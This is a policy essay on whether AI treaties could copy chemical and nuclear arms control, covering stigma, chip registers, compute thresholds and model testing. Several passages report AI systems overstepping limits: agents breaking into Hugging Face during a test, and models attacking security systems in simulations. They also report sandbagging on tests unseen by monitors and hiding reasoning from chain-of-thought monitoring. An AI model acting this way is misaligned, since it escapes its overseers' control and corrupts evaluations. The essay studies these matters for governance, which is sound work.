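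Anthropic has already allowed technology companies to use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. To show the scale of repairs, he cited the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system, which had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

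A ban that took these models away from defenders would leave attackers with the weights they had already downloaded. Later that month the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It linked the falling cost of these attacks to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, so better routine security would also have helped.

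An AI treaty would almost certainly need an exception for defence, much broader than the CWC's one-tonne allowance. Biopreparat showed how a state can use such an exception to hide a weapons programme. A cyber agency could use the same model to repair its own country's networks and to attack a rival's.

### When the builder is also at risk

Germs can escape and infect the people who make them, and a norm-only ban on AI might hold if governments feared a similar loss of control. OpenAI had a warning on a smaller scale in 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test.

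OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, and some larger runs for longer. It also built a test to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the simulations, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

The incident made OpenAI more careful, but the company restarted its large training run and released a more capable model. The Soviet Union also continued its weapons programme after the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Neither accident threatened the survival of the state or company responsible, so these cases don't show how a government would respond to a much larger danger. They do suggest that a state or company will continue if it expects to manage the risk.

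### What a ban would require of OpenAI

Suppose a treaty banned possession of any AI system that could take over a hardened company network without human help. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months when AISI published its results. OpenAI could quickly stop serving the model, because customers reach it through its servers and do not have the weights.

It would then have to destroy the weights, including backups and the intermediate versions that developers save during training. Inspectors could watch it delete the copies it declared, but could not rule out another copy elsewhere. The OPCW had the same problem with Syria's declaration, but a hidden copy of the weights could be on a drive small enough to fit in a pocket.

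It would be difficult to remove only the forbidden skill and keep the rest of the product. OpenAI trains the model to refuse certain requests, but AISI's test showed that the skill remains. Removing the skill itself could damage the programming ability that customers pay for, and the company's next model would probably acquire the skill again as its general ability improved.

Inspectors could at least establish a violation. When AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, the model took over the network in all 12 attempts, so it clearly has the capability. It would be much harder to prove that a model lacks it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but it might have succeeded in another test or with more time. A developer could also train a model to fail tests, whereas a chemical has the same properties whether or not an inspector is sampling it. OpenAI's *Safety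 overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, when researchers pushed it to evade them.

A narrower treaty could let OpenAI keep selling Astra as long as it maintained adequate safeguards, which would be close to what the company already does. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts still got past the model's refusals, though OpenAI also uses automated filters and monitors accounts. Negotiators would have to decide what failure rate to allow and accept some disruption for defenders, since OpenAI concedes that its checks sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work.

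### Does generality make a ban unworkable?

The best argument against copying either treaty is that dangerous skills come with general ability, so states could not ban the skills without limiting that ability, which companies sell and armed forces want. If states banned only the military version, inspectors would often find the same model in both military and civilian use. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concludes that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible". AI Frontiers would instead rely on standards and existing regulators, such as the bodies that oversee civil aviation and medicines.

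This argument is very strong against a ban on one skill inside an otherwise legal model. Astra is a good example. The argument is weaker against treaties that define the violation differently.

States could ban the use of AI for a narrow purpose. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI rules should follow the law of armed conflict, which judges weapons by their intended use and foreseeable effects. The CWC's general purpose criterion rests on a similar idea. A ban on autonomous attacks against hospitals would leave Astra on sale and could apply to future models without naming them. But inspectors could hardly verify it in advance, because a model can be given a new purpose without any visible alteration. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues give the example of a logistics model that an army reassigns to targeting. They also found that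 nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements since 1817 had no oversight, so a purpose ban without inspectors would not be unusual, though it would share the BWC's lack of verification.

A ban on deployment without safeguards would be easier to check, at least for products on sale. However, users can remove the safeguards from published weights, so the ban would in practice forbid open-weight releases of sufficiently dangerous models. It would also do nothing about a government that secretly used a model without safeguards, unless inspectors could enter its facilities.

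The remaining option is to ban training above a certain scale. Because states cannot separate the dangerous skill from general ability, this would limit both. Inspectors could examine chips and data centres, so this option suits the CWC model best. It would also give up the most benefits, because it would hold back medical research, programming and cyber defence along with hacking. That loss is easier to justify if the aim is to prevent superintelligence than if it is to prevent break-ins, which defenders can also use AI to stop.

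Negotiators would still have to choose the limit before knowing what a larger model could do. AISI built Zero Energy to be difficult, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

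## Whether stigma could hold a ban on dangerous AI without verification

If inspectors cannot reliably check a ban on dangerous AI, the ban will depend on governments and companies being unwilling to break it. Most research on this kind of restraint concerns chemical and nuclear weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although in 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that a taboo is part of the reason countries have not used them.

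A taboo in this sense is people's belief that an act is wrong and dangerous, and that something terrible will follow if anyone does it. A record of good behaviour is not enough to make a taboo. In the compliance condition, a taboo raises N, the loss a government suffers from cheating even if nobody finds out. It can also raise S, because governments punish an act more readily when it disgusts their voters.

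### How gas and nuclear weapons became taboo

Most new weapons, from the crossbow to firearms, provoked moral outrage at first but later became accepted, according to Bunk's *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo*, an extract from an essay by the political scientist Richard Price. Poison gas did not gain the same acceptance. In his book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price looked for the reason in the way diplomats, soldiers and newspapers had talked about gas since the 1890s.

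He found that the stigma against gas owed a good deal to luck and politics. Governments banned gas shells in 1899, before any army had used them, so gas was already suspect when it was first used in battle. In the 1920s propagandists exaggerated the danger of gas raids on cities, which helped bring about the Geneva Protocol. Using gas became a mark of "uncivilised" conduct, but European governments were quicker to overlook it when the victims lived outside Europe, as in Italy's war in Ethiopia. Colonial powers had made a similar excuse about expanding bullets, as Trabucco recalled for the Hoover Institution, arguing that the 1899 ban on those bullets applied only to wars between Europeans.

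Price (2013) argues in *taboo or not taboo 2*, a blog post written after the sarin attack on Ghouta, that a taboo can survive violations. This depends on how violators justify themselves and how others respond. During the First World War, some people defended gas as kinder than bayonets and shells. Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s but denied it, and in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* Price says the denials helped mark gas as aberrant. Other governments largely ignored Iraq's attacks, whereas Ghouta caused an international outcry and pushed Syria to join the CWC. About 100,000 earlier deaths in Syria from other weapons had not led any country to consider intervening.

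Price concluded that the Ghouta gas attack had strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons. He was right that there would be no rush of imitators, but he was too hopeful about Syria, whose forces kept using them. His test is also rather easy to pass. If both restraint and violations that the attacker denies count as evidence of a taboo, only an open and unapologetic gas attack would count against it.

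Tannenwald's evidence for a nuclear taboo comes from what officials said in public and in private, from treaties that narrow the lawful uses of the weapons, and from changes in military planning. She says the taboo developed because the anti-nuclear movement pressured governments, the Soviet Union used the issue to embarrass the United States, some leaders had moral doubts, and each year without nuclear war made using the weapons harder to justify. The American government resisted any ban on use throughout, because it relied on nuclear threats for its defence, so the taboo is hard to explain as a product of the strongest country's interests.

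In an earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald compared American decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation is a weaker explanation for American restraint in those wars.

### Were these weapons simply not worth using?

Sceptics reply that governments give up weapons they don't need and then claim moral credit for it. Gas fits this account well. Generals in the First World War expected it to break the stalemate, and the developer of one British device calculated that mass production would cut the cost of killing Germans to sixteen shillings each, according to *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*. But gas did not win the war for anyone. Soldiers got masks, and it caused only about 1% of military deaths. Armies that used gas later mostly used it against people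 who had no masks and could not retaliate with gas. Price would point to racism and indifference in some of these cases, but a general who cared only about results would also have chosen victims who lacked protection.

The nuclear cases also don't clearly show that stigma prevented use. In 1967 four scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that small nuclear weapons would do little good against guerrillas scattered through the Vietnamese jungle. A president with no moral objection might therefore still have decided not to use them.

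The explanations are hard to separate because each can cause the other. Price argues that gas was never as effective as its reputation suggested, partly because the taboo held back its use. An army that doesn't expect to use a weapon won't train with it or improve it much, so it stays less useful. But the taboo probably could not have developed if gas had been winning wars. This matters for AI because armed forces already find it useful.

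### What people say when the banned weapon works better

Survey experiments can separate the two explanations better than history can, because researchers can vary how well the weapon works while holding everything else constant. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles. About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success, and about half did when the conventional missiles had only a 45% chance.

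Sagan and Valentino tested a harsher scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In it, Iran had started a war, and the United States could either continue an invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% did when it would kill two million.

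People may also hide their views on a taboo subject. Christopher Blair, Jonathan Chu and Joshua Schwartz allowed for this in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (2022) by using a list experiment. Respondents see several statements and report only how many they agree with. Half of them get an extra statement in favour of using chemical weapons, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. The researchers estimated that 10% to 17% of Americans concealed their support when asked directly, so the stigma evidently made these people lie without changing their minds.

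The experiments closest to the AI case are about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became noticeably more willing to develop them when they heard that other countries or armed groups were doing so.

The survey respondents were answering questions about imaginary situations, and the public does not decide whether to launch missiles. Officials who know what a nuclear war would involve may be more reluctant than respondents who spend two minutes on a survey. Still, the results count against relying on public revulsion to restrain a government that thinks a banned AI system would save its soldiers' lives, particularly if it also suspects its rivals of having one.

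### Four conditions, three kinds of ban

The stigma against gas and nuclear weapons benefited from visible victims, a clear line between permitted and forbidden acts, and violators whom others could usually identify. The low military value of gas also helped. Some AI bans meet these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Ban on a use, such as autonomous attacks on hospitals | Capability ban, such as one on models that can take over hardened networks | Ban on developing superintelligence |
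|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes, once an attack happens | None until someone uses the model | None until the system exists, when it may be too late |
| Clear line | Fairly clear for the target, less so for "autonomous" | Depends on the test and the pass mark | No natural line; a compute threshold is clear but arbitrary |
| Identifiable violator | Often difficult in cyberspace | Easy for a product on sale, hard for a secret model | Easy for an announced project, hard for a secret one |
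| Low military value | Yes for hospitals, no for most military targets | No | No, unless governments expect to lose control of it |

Stigma would best support a ban on using AI to attack hospitals, because people already regard such attacks as shameful and a photograph of a darkened intensive care unit needs no technical explanation. However, most of that stigma comes from the choice of target rather than the use of AI, so it would not help sustain a ban on autonomous attacks against enemy radars.

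Drawing a clear line is the main difficulty for a capability ban. Tannenwald describes a long contest over nuclear weapons. Many officers held that technology is morally neutral and that only how people use it matters. Their opponents, who prevailed, held that any use of a nuclear weapon was wrong, however small the bomb. For general-purpose AI, the officers' view has a big advantage, because hardly anyone will feel revulsion at a model that mostly helps people write software.

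The word "superintelligence" is frightening enough to attract stigma, but a ban on it would be harder to support this way because developers approach it by building many ordinary models, and few people will be horrified by an amount of computing measured in FLOP. Campaigners could instead try to stigmatise recklessness, since a country that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger its own citizens as well as everyone else. That would require governments to believe in the danger before it had hurt anyone. Leaders have no memory of an AI crisis comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which, as Lewis points out, inspired a generation of arms agreements among leaders who also remembered the Second World War.

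### Why hidden possession escapes stigma

The nuclear taboo has never covered possession. Nine countries own nuclear weapons, and their armed forces openly prepare to use them. For most of the last century, the great powers likewise kept large stocks of chemical weapons while mostly condemning one another for using them. The ban on using chemical weapons took effect in 1928. The CWC's ban on possessing them, which inspectors verify, took effect 69 years later.

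Price's account of how a taboo works suggests why. A gas attack produces casualties, the attacker has to deny or defend it, and other governments have to react in public. Each round of accusation and denial reminds everyone that gas is forbidden. When a government secretly stores a banned weapon, other governments don't know about it and so can't react. The only remaining restraint is the conscience of the people who know, and the government chose those people. If the stockpile is discovered, the government can call it a defensive measure or a deterrent, which is much easier to defend than a gas attack.

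In the compliance condition, p, the probability of timely detection, approaches 100% when a banned capability is used openly, provided that investigators can tell who was responsible. When possession is hidden, p stays low and the ban depends almost entirely on N. The BWC banned possession without providing for inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret Biopreparat program while the treaty was in force. A norm-only AI treaty would run the same risk of secret violations if it banned models that fit on a portable drive, and a smaller risk if it banned only attacks with visible effects, such as a hospital losing power.

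### Companies that set their own limits

AI companies have already made some norm-only commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, which on paper is close to a ban on development.

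In practice the companies choose the thresholds and judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's policy, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for a "Critical" one. The policy does not forbid OpenAI to build either kind of model. GPT-6 Astra, the model that took over the British test network, has a Critical rating for cybersecurity, and OpenAI sells it. A taboo would make a company ashamed to have built such a model, but OpenAI published the rating itself.

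Outsiders could discover some breaches. If a company sold a model without the safeguards it had promised, testers could find out by trying the product. If the company skipped a test, or let its own researchers use a dangerous model without protection, probably only its staff would know. A company can also avoid a breach by changing the promise. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it rewrote the policy to make a pause depend largely on what its competitors were doing.

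Publishing a threshold at least lets journalists and employees see when a company weakens it, since they can compare the old text with the new one. That exposure harms the company, but only slightly.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, reached an understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans, which goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced it in a television interview the day after they met (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

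Bessent described the commitment in more than one way. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the Trump administration's abbreviation for superintelligence), but also that neither side should launch a *major* military operation without human involvement. The second version is much looser, because an officer could order an offensive and leave AI to pick every target in it.

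The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

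Evidence of a breach would be hard to find. If drones destroyed forty vehicles in ten minutes, the wreckage would look the same whether an officer had studied each target, approved the whole list at a glance or known nothing about it. The records that could show what the officer did are on the attacker's own computers. The other side might learn the truth from captured equipment or an informant. It could also ask the attacker's government, since the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The accused government could deny everything, as in consultations under the BWC.

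The norm that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons is still worth having because it keeps human reluctance in the process, provided that the human has time to feel any. AI models that advise people do not automatically share that reluctance. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put three models released in 2025 through simulated nuclear crises and found that Claude and Gemini treated nuclear strikes as legitimate options, with little sign of the nuclear taboo. GPT-5.2 at least tried to keep its strikes limited.

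Price's work also suggests that how an army explains killing civilians can show whether the norm is taking hold. An army that insists a human chose the target is treating machine decisions as shameful, but if it blames the software and expects sympathy, the norm has failed.

### Staff, scientists and investors

Stigma can influence the people who build AI as well as political leaders. Frontier AI depends on a fairly small number of skilled people, who can easily find other jobs and can expose violations they see. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons.

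Scientists can also punish one another. When the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had made the first gene-edited babies, colleagues around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. A similar reaction could make careers in superintelligence research unattractive. Stigma among investors could also matter, because frontier training is so expensive. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them, citing the political climate and falling orders, even though the United States had never joined the treaty that bans them.

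Stigma would work best against companies in open societies. A government with a secret programme can screen its recruits, fund the work itself and tell its scientists that the enemy is ahead. The Manhattan Project employed thousands of scientists, and only one, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project.

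Companies' staff do not reliably favour caution either. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and major investors also pressed for his return. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of endangering anyone, so the episode did not directly test attitudes to safety. But it showed how quickly employees with valuable shares and an admired leader can unite against the people meant to restrain the company.

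*The Tragedy of Productivity* takes the pessimistic argument further, arguing that chemical and biological weapons bring their owners disgrace, but building the most advanced AI brings prestige, and holding back looks like weakness. This would be worse for a norm-only ban than indifference, because a government or company would lose standing by complying. Bessent illustrated the problem in the interview about Shenzhen when he said that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement, and also that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

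Prestige can change, as it did when campaigners made landmines and cluster bombs disreputable within a few years. But Trabucco warns that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power, and stigma has already weakened under much less pressure. Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, when two executives wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI. The United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the 1997 treaty against landmines, which has no permanent inspectors, because they fear an invasion by Russia, which never joined.

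Those five countries withdrew openly and gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires. A minefield along a border is also hard to hide. A government that changed its mind about a norm-only ban on AI development, however, could start training a banned system in secret and remain a member.

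## What inspectors could check in AI development

Inspectors need something they can count to catch a government that trains a banned system in secret. They count tonnes of chemicals in a chemical plant, and the nearest equivalent in AI development is the specialised chip. Engineers have designed most of their proposed checks around these chips because they are expensive, carry serial numbers and come from very few factories. No treaty inspector has yet entered an AI data centre, so the evidence consists of designs, prototypes and American experience with controlling chip exports.

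### Registering the chips

An AI counterpart of a Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) declaration would begin with a list of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted one version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would require governments to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Each H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

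Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would move these chips into declared data centres and hand over a register of the chips' type, number and location, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as broken and take it elsewhere.

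Inspectors would then compare the register with the chips in the racks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out steps for checking exported American chips, and treaty inspectors could follow much the same ones. The company first sends its inventory, a plan of the racks, its shipping records and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. On site, the inspectors pick a random sample of chips, read the serial numbers, take photographs and report any discrepancies.

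Serial numbers are easy to fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check who their guides are and whether the equipment works. It would be safer still to switch a chip on and test whether it holds the secret cryptographic key that its manufacturer built in, because that key can't be copied from a label.

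Inspectors could also check chips without visiting the data centre, by picking a few serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption.

Another remote check estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. A network of such servers would cost between 2.5 and 12.5 million dollars a year. Nvidia is developing a version of this check, and in March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported chips. But an owner can delay replies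 or take control of one of the servers, and a chip stored in a warehouse sends no reply.

### How many chips a banned training run needs

With a register, inspectors can work out how much training a site could do. They also need an estimate of utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves in practice. Then

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (top speed × utilisation × seconds)

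Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Suppose a developer wants to reach that limit in 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, with H100s at 50% utilisation. If the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones, each chip achieves about 989 trillion operations a second:

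10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 390 chips

With 16-bit numbers, the developer would need 780 chips. At 2025 prices, 390 chips cost about 12 million dollars. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100s consume about 10 megawatts, so 390 would draw roughly 0.4 megawatts. The table applies the same assumptions to larger runs.

| Training run finished in 30 days | H100s needed | Power | What an outsider could see |
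|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | 0.4 MW | Cooling units like those on a supermarket or hospital |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 4 MW | More cooling than usual, which satellite images may not reveal |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39,000 | 39 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, clear in satellite images |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 390,000 | 390 MW | A giant data centre that would be very hard to hide |

The site with 390 chips would be far above the declaration limit of 16, so its owner would break the treaty by not declaring it. As with an undeclared chemical plant, inspectors would not have to prove what the site was for, but they would need a reason to look inside an ordinary building. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would make violations much easier to detect, but it would also allow models trained with up to a hundred times more computation. Under either limit, a developer who trained more slowly would be harder to detect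 because they would need fewer chips. For example, 130 chips could finish the smallest run in 90 days.

The developer could also split the chips across 25 sites, with no more than 16 at each. Each site would use about as much electricity as two home car chargers. The draft treaty counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, but inspectors would first have to find out that the chips were connected.

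Training normally needs very fast links between chips, so splitting it across separate sites is slow, but this obstacle is shrinking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is well below the limit.

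### Confirming what the chips did

A banned run could go unnoticed among the lawful work at a large declared data centre. With 10,000 H100s, a developer could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. An annual visit, which is more than most chemical plants receive, would almost certainly miss it. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors, cameras and sensors on site all the time, and would switch off any chips whose work nobody can check.

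AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares an unapproved training run under such supervision to a plane trying to take off without the control tower noticing. The comparison is fair for a site with permanent inspectors if they can tell one kind of computation from another.

Inspectors could start with sensors that measure power use and data traffic between chips. Training makes chips exchange much more data than *inference*, the everyday use of a finished model, and keeps power consumption high for long periods. According to Ansari, software that reads such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. It could also raise many false alarms. If one job in a hundred is banned training, and the software misses 5% of those jobs and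 wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about five alarms in six will be false.

Inspectors can get stronger evidence by rerunning part of the training. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the code and data. An inspector picks an interval, reruns it and checks that it leads from one saved copy to the next. The inspector also adds up the declared jobs and compares the total with what the chips could have done, judging by their power use. If the two match, the chips had little capacity left for a secret job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several problems that engineers still have to solve, including how to spot code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

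### Checking the work without seeing it

Rerunning a company's training would expose its model, data and methods, the secrets that governments and companies refuse inspections to protect. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes using *hashes* to avoid this. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing anything in the file changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

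The data centre would produce hashes of its code, data and models as it worked, and send the inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors would later select some of them, and the operator would send the matching files to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and guarded together. Computers there would check that the files matched the hashes, test whether the work had followed the rules and release only the result. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile plant, the system would let inspectors check compliance without revealing secret designs.

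The inspectors also need to know that the hashes are genuine. Some AI chips already have a feature called *confidential computing*, which hides data from the machine's owner and certifies which program ran. Ansari points out that on the H100 this feature does not yet cover work spread over many chips. Frontier training uses thousands. Each government would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because outsiders cannot verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

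Harack and colleagues therefore suggest putting separate devices on the network cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for one that sits between a data centre's chips and the outside world. The device removes places where the operator could hide a message, such as spare fields in the data packets and small variations in timing, and then hashes the contents. A passive optical splitter copies the hashes on their way to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaking out. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

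Inspectors would not have to check every record. If an operator has falsified a share f of the records and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. If the operator falsified only one in ten thousand, the chance would drop to 27%.

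Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would monitor only the cables, so guards would still have to stop anyone from walking out with a portable drive. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but the work itself could still take place inside.

| Check | Readiness | Main difficulty |
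|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Possible now | Needs many inspectors |
| Register of chips | Near term | Chips that owners have already resold |
| Location by reply time | Near term | Unplugged chips and manipulated delays |
| Recognising training from power and network signals | Possible now if the operator cooperates | Untested against disguise |
| Confidential computing for large training runs | Needs research | Trust in the chip's manufacturer |
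| Hashing devices on network cables | Design only | Secret work inside, and smuggled drives |
| Neutral data centre | Proposal only | Must be secure against both governments |
| Rerunning parts of training | Needs research | Forged records and inexact repeats |
| Operation counters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development | About 4 more years to spread |

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. By the time they are ready, chip production may also be less concentrated, which would make them harder to impose. Ansari suggests requiring only that tampering leave evidence, as it does with nuclear inspectors' seals, which is an easier standard to meet than building a device nobody can tamper with.

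Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort, counted from when they start building the verification system. For detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. Their optimism about data centres deserves some weight because they deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small sites.

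### Testing the finished model

Inspectors would also want to test the models themselves. As with the British cyber tests, the results can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

Capability tests could still alert inspectors to a possible violation. If a treaty had frozen both large training runs and research, models should stop improving, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests treating an unexplained jump in test scores as a reason to investigate. Inspectors could test only the models that developers handed over.

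Until recently, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer gave evaluators a useful second source of evidence, because it may reveal a plan to fail a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Inspectors should therefore expect this evidence to get weaker as models get better.

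Developers can also add abilities without a large new training run. They can train an existing model a little further, train a small model on a stronger one's outputs, or give a finished model more computing time for each answer. Scher and colleagues would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP for this reason. By the earlier calculation, 39 H100s could reach that cap in a month.

### Why research is harder to check than hardware

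Limits on chips would not hold AI at its present level for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. A lasting ban on superintelligence might have to cover some of that research too. Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a restriction on research, but does not say which research states should ban.

Counting chips is much less useful for monitoring AI research. Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations were developed with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s fit in one server and could do that much work in about a day and a half. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. In this respect, AI research resembles germ weapons work more than nerve gas production.

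Researchers in a secret laboratory would still eventually want a large cluster, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and the large clusters would be monitored. Under one of the best proposals in the catalogue, inspectors, or software acting for them, would review the code of every large training run for undeclared methods. They might never find the laboratory, but they could stop it from using its discoveries on monitored chips.

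Eight of the 28 measures target secret projects. They include whistleblowing, intelligence work, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Another 12 apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as former AI developers, and include resident auditors, software that screens code for banned research, and advance registration of experiments. Five concern the use of declared chips. The remaining three would keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher concedes that a few measures, such as speeches by national leaders against cheating, are not verification in the usual sense.

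Inspectors may find it easier to track researchers than their ideas. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget to develop a frontier model. *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have an international agency interview such researchers and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. Many of the people monitored would have done nothing wrong, and an authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics.

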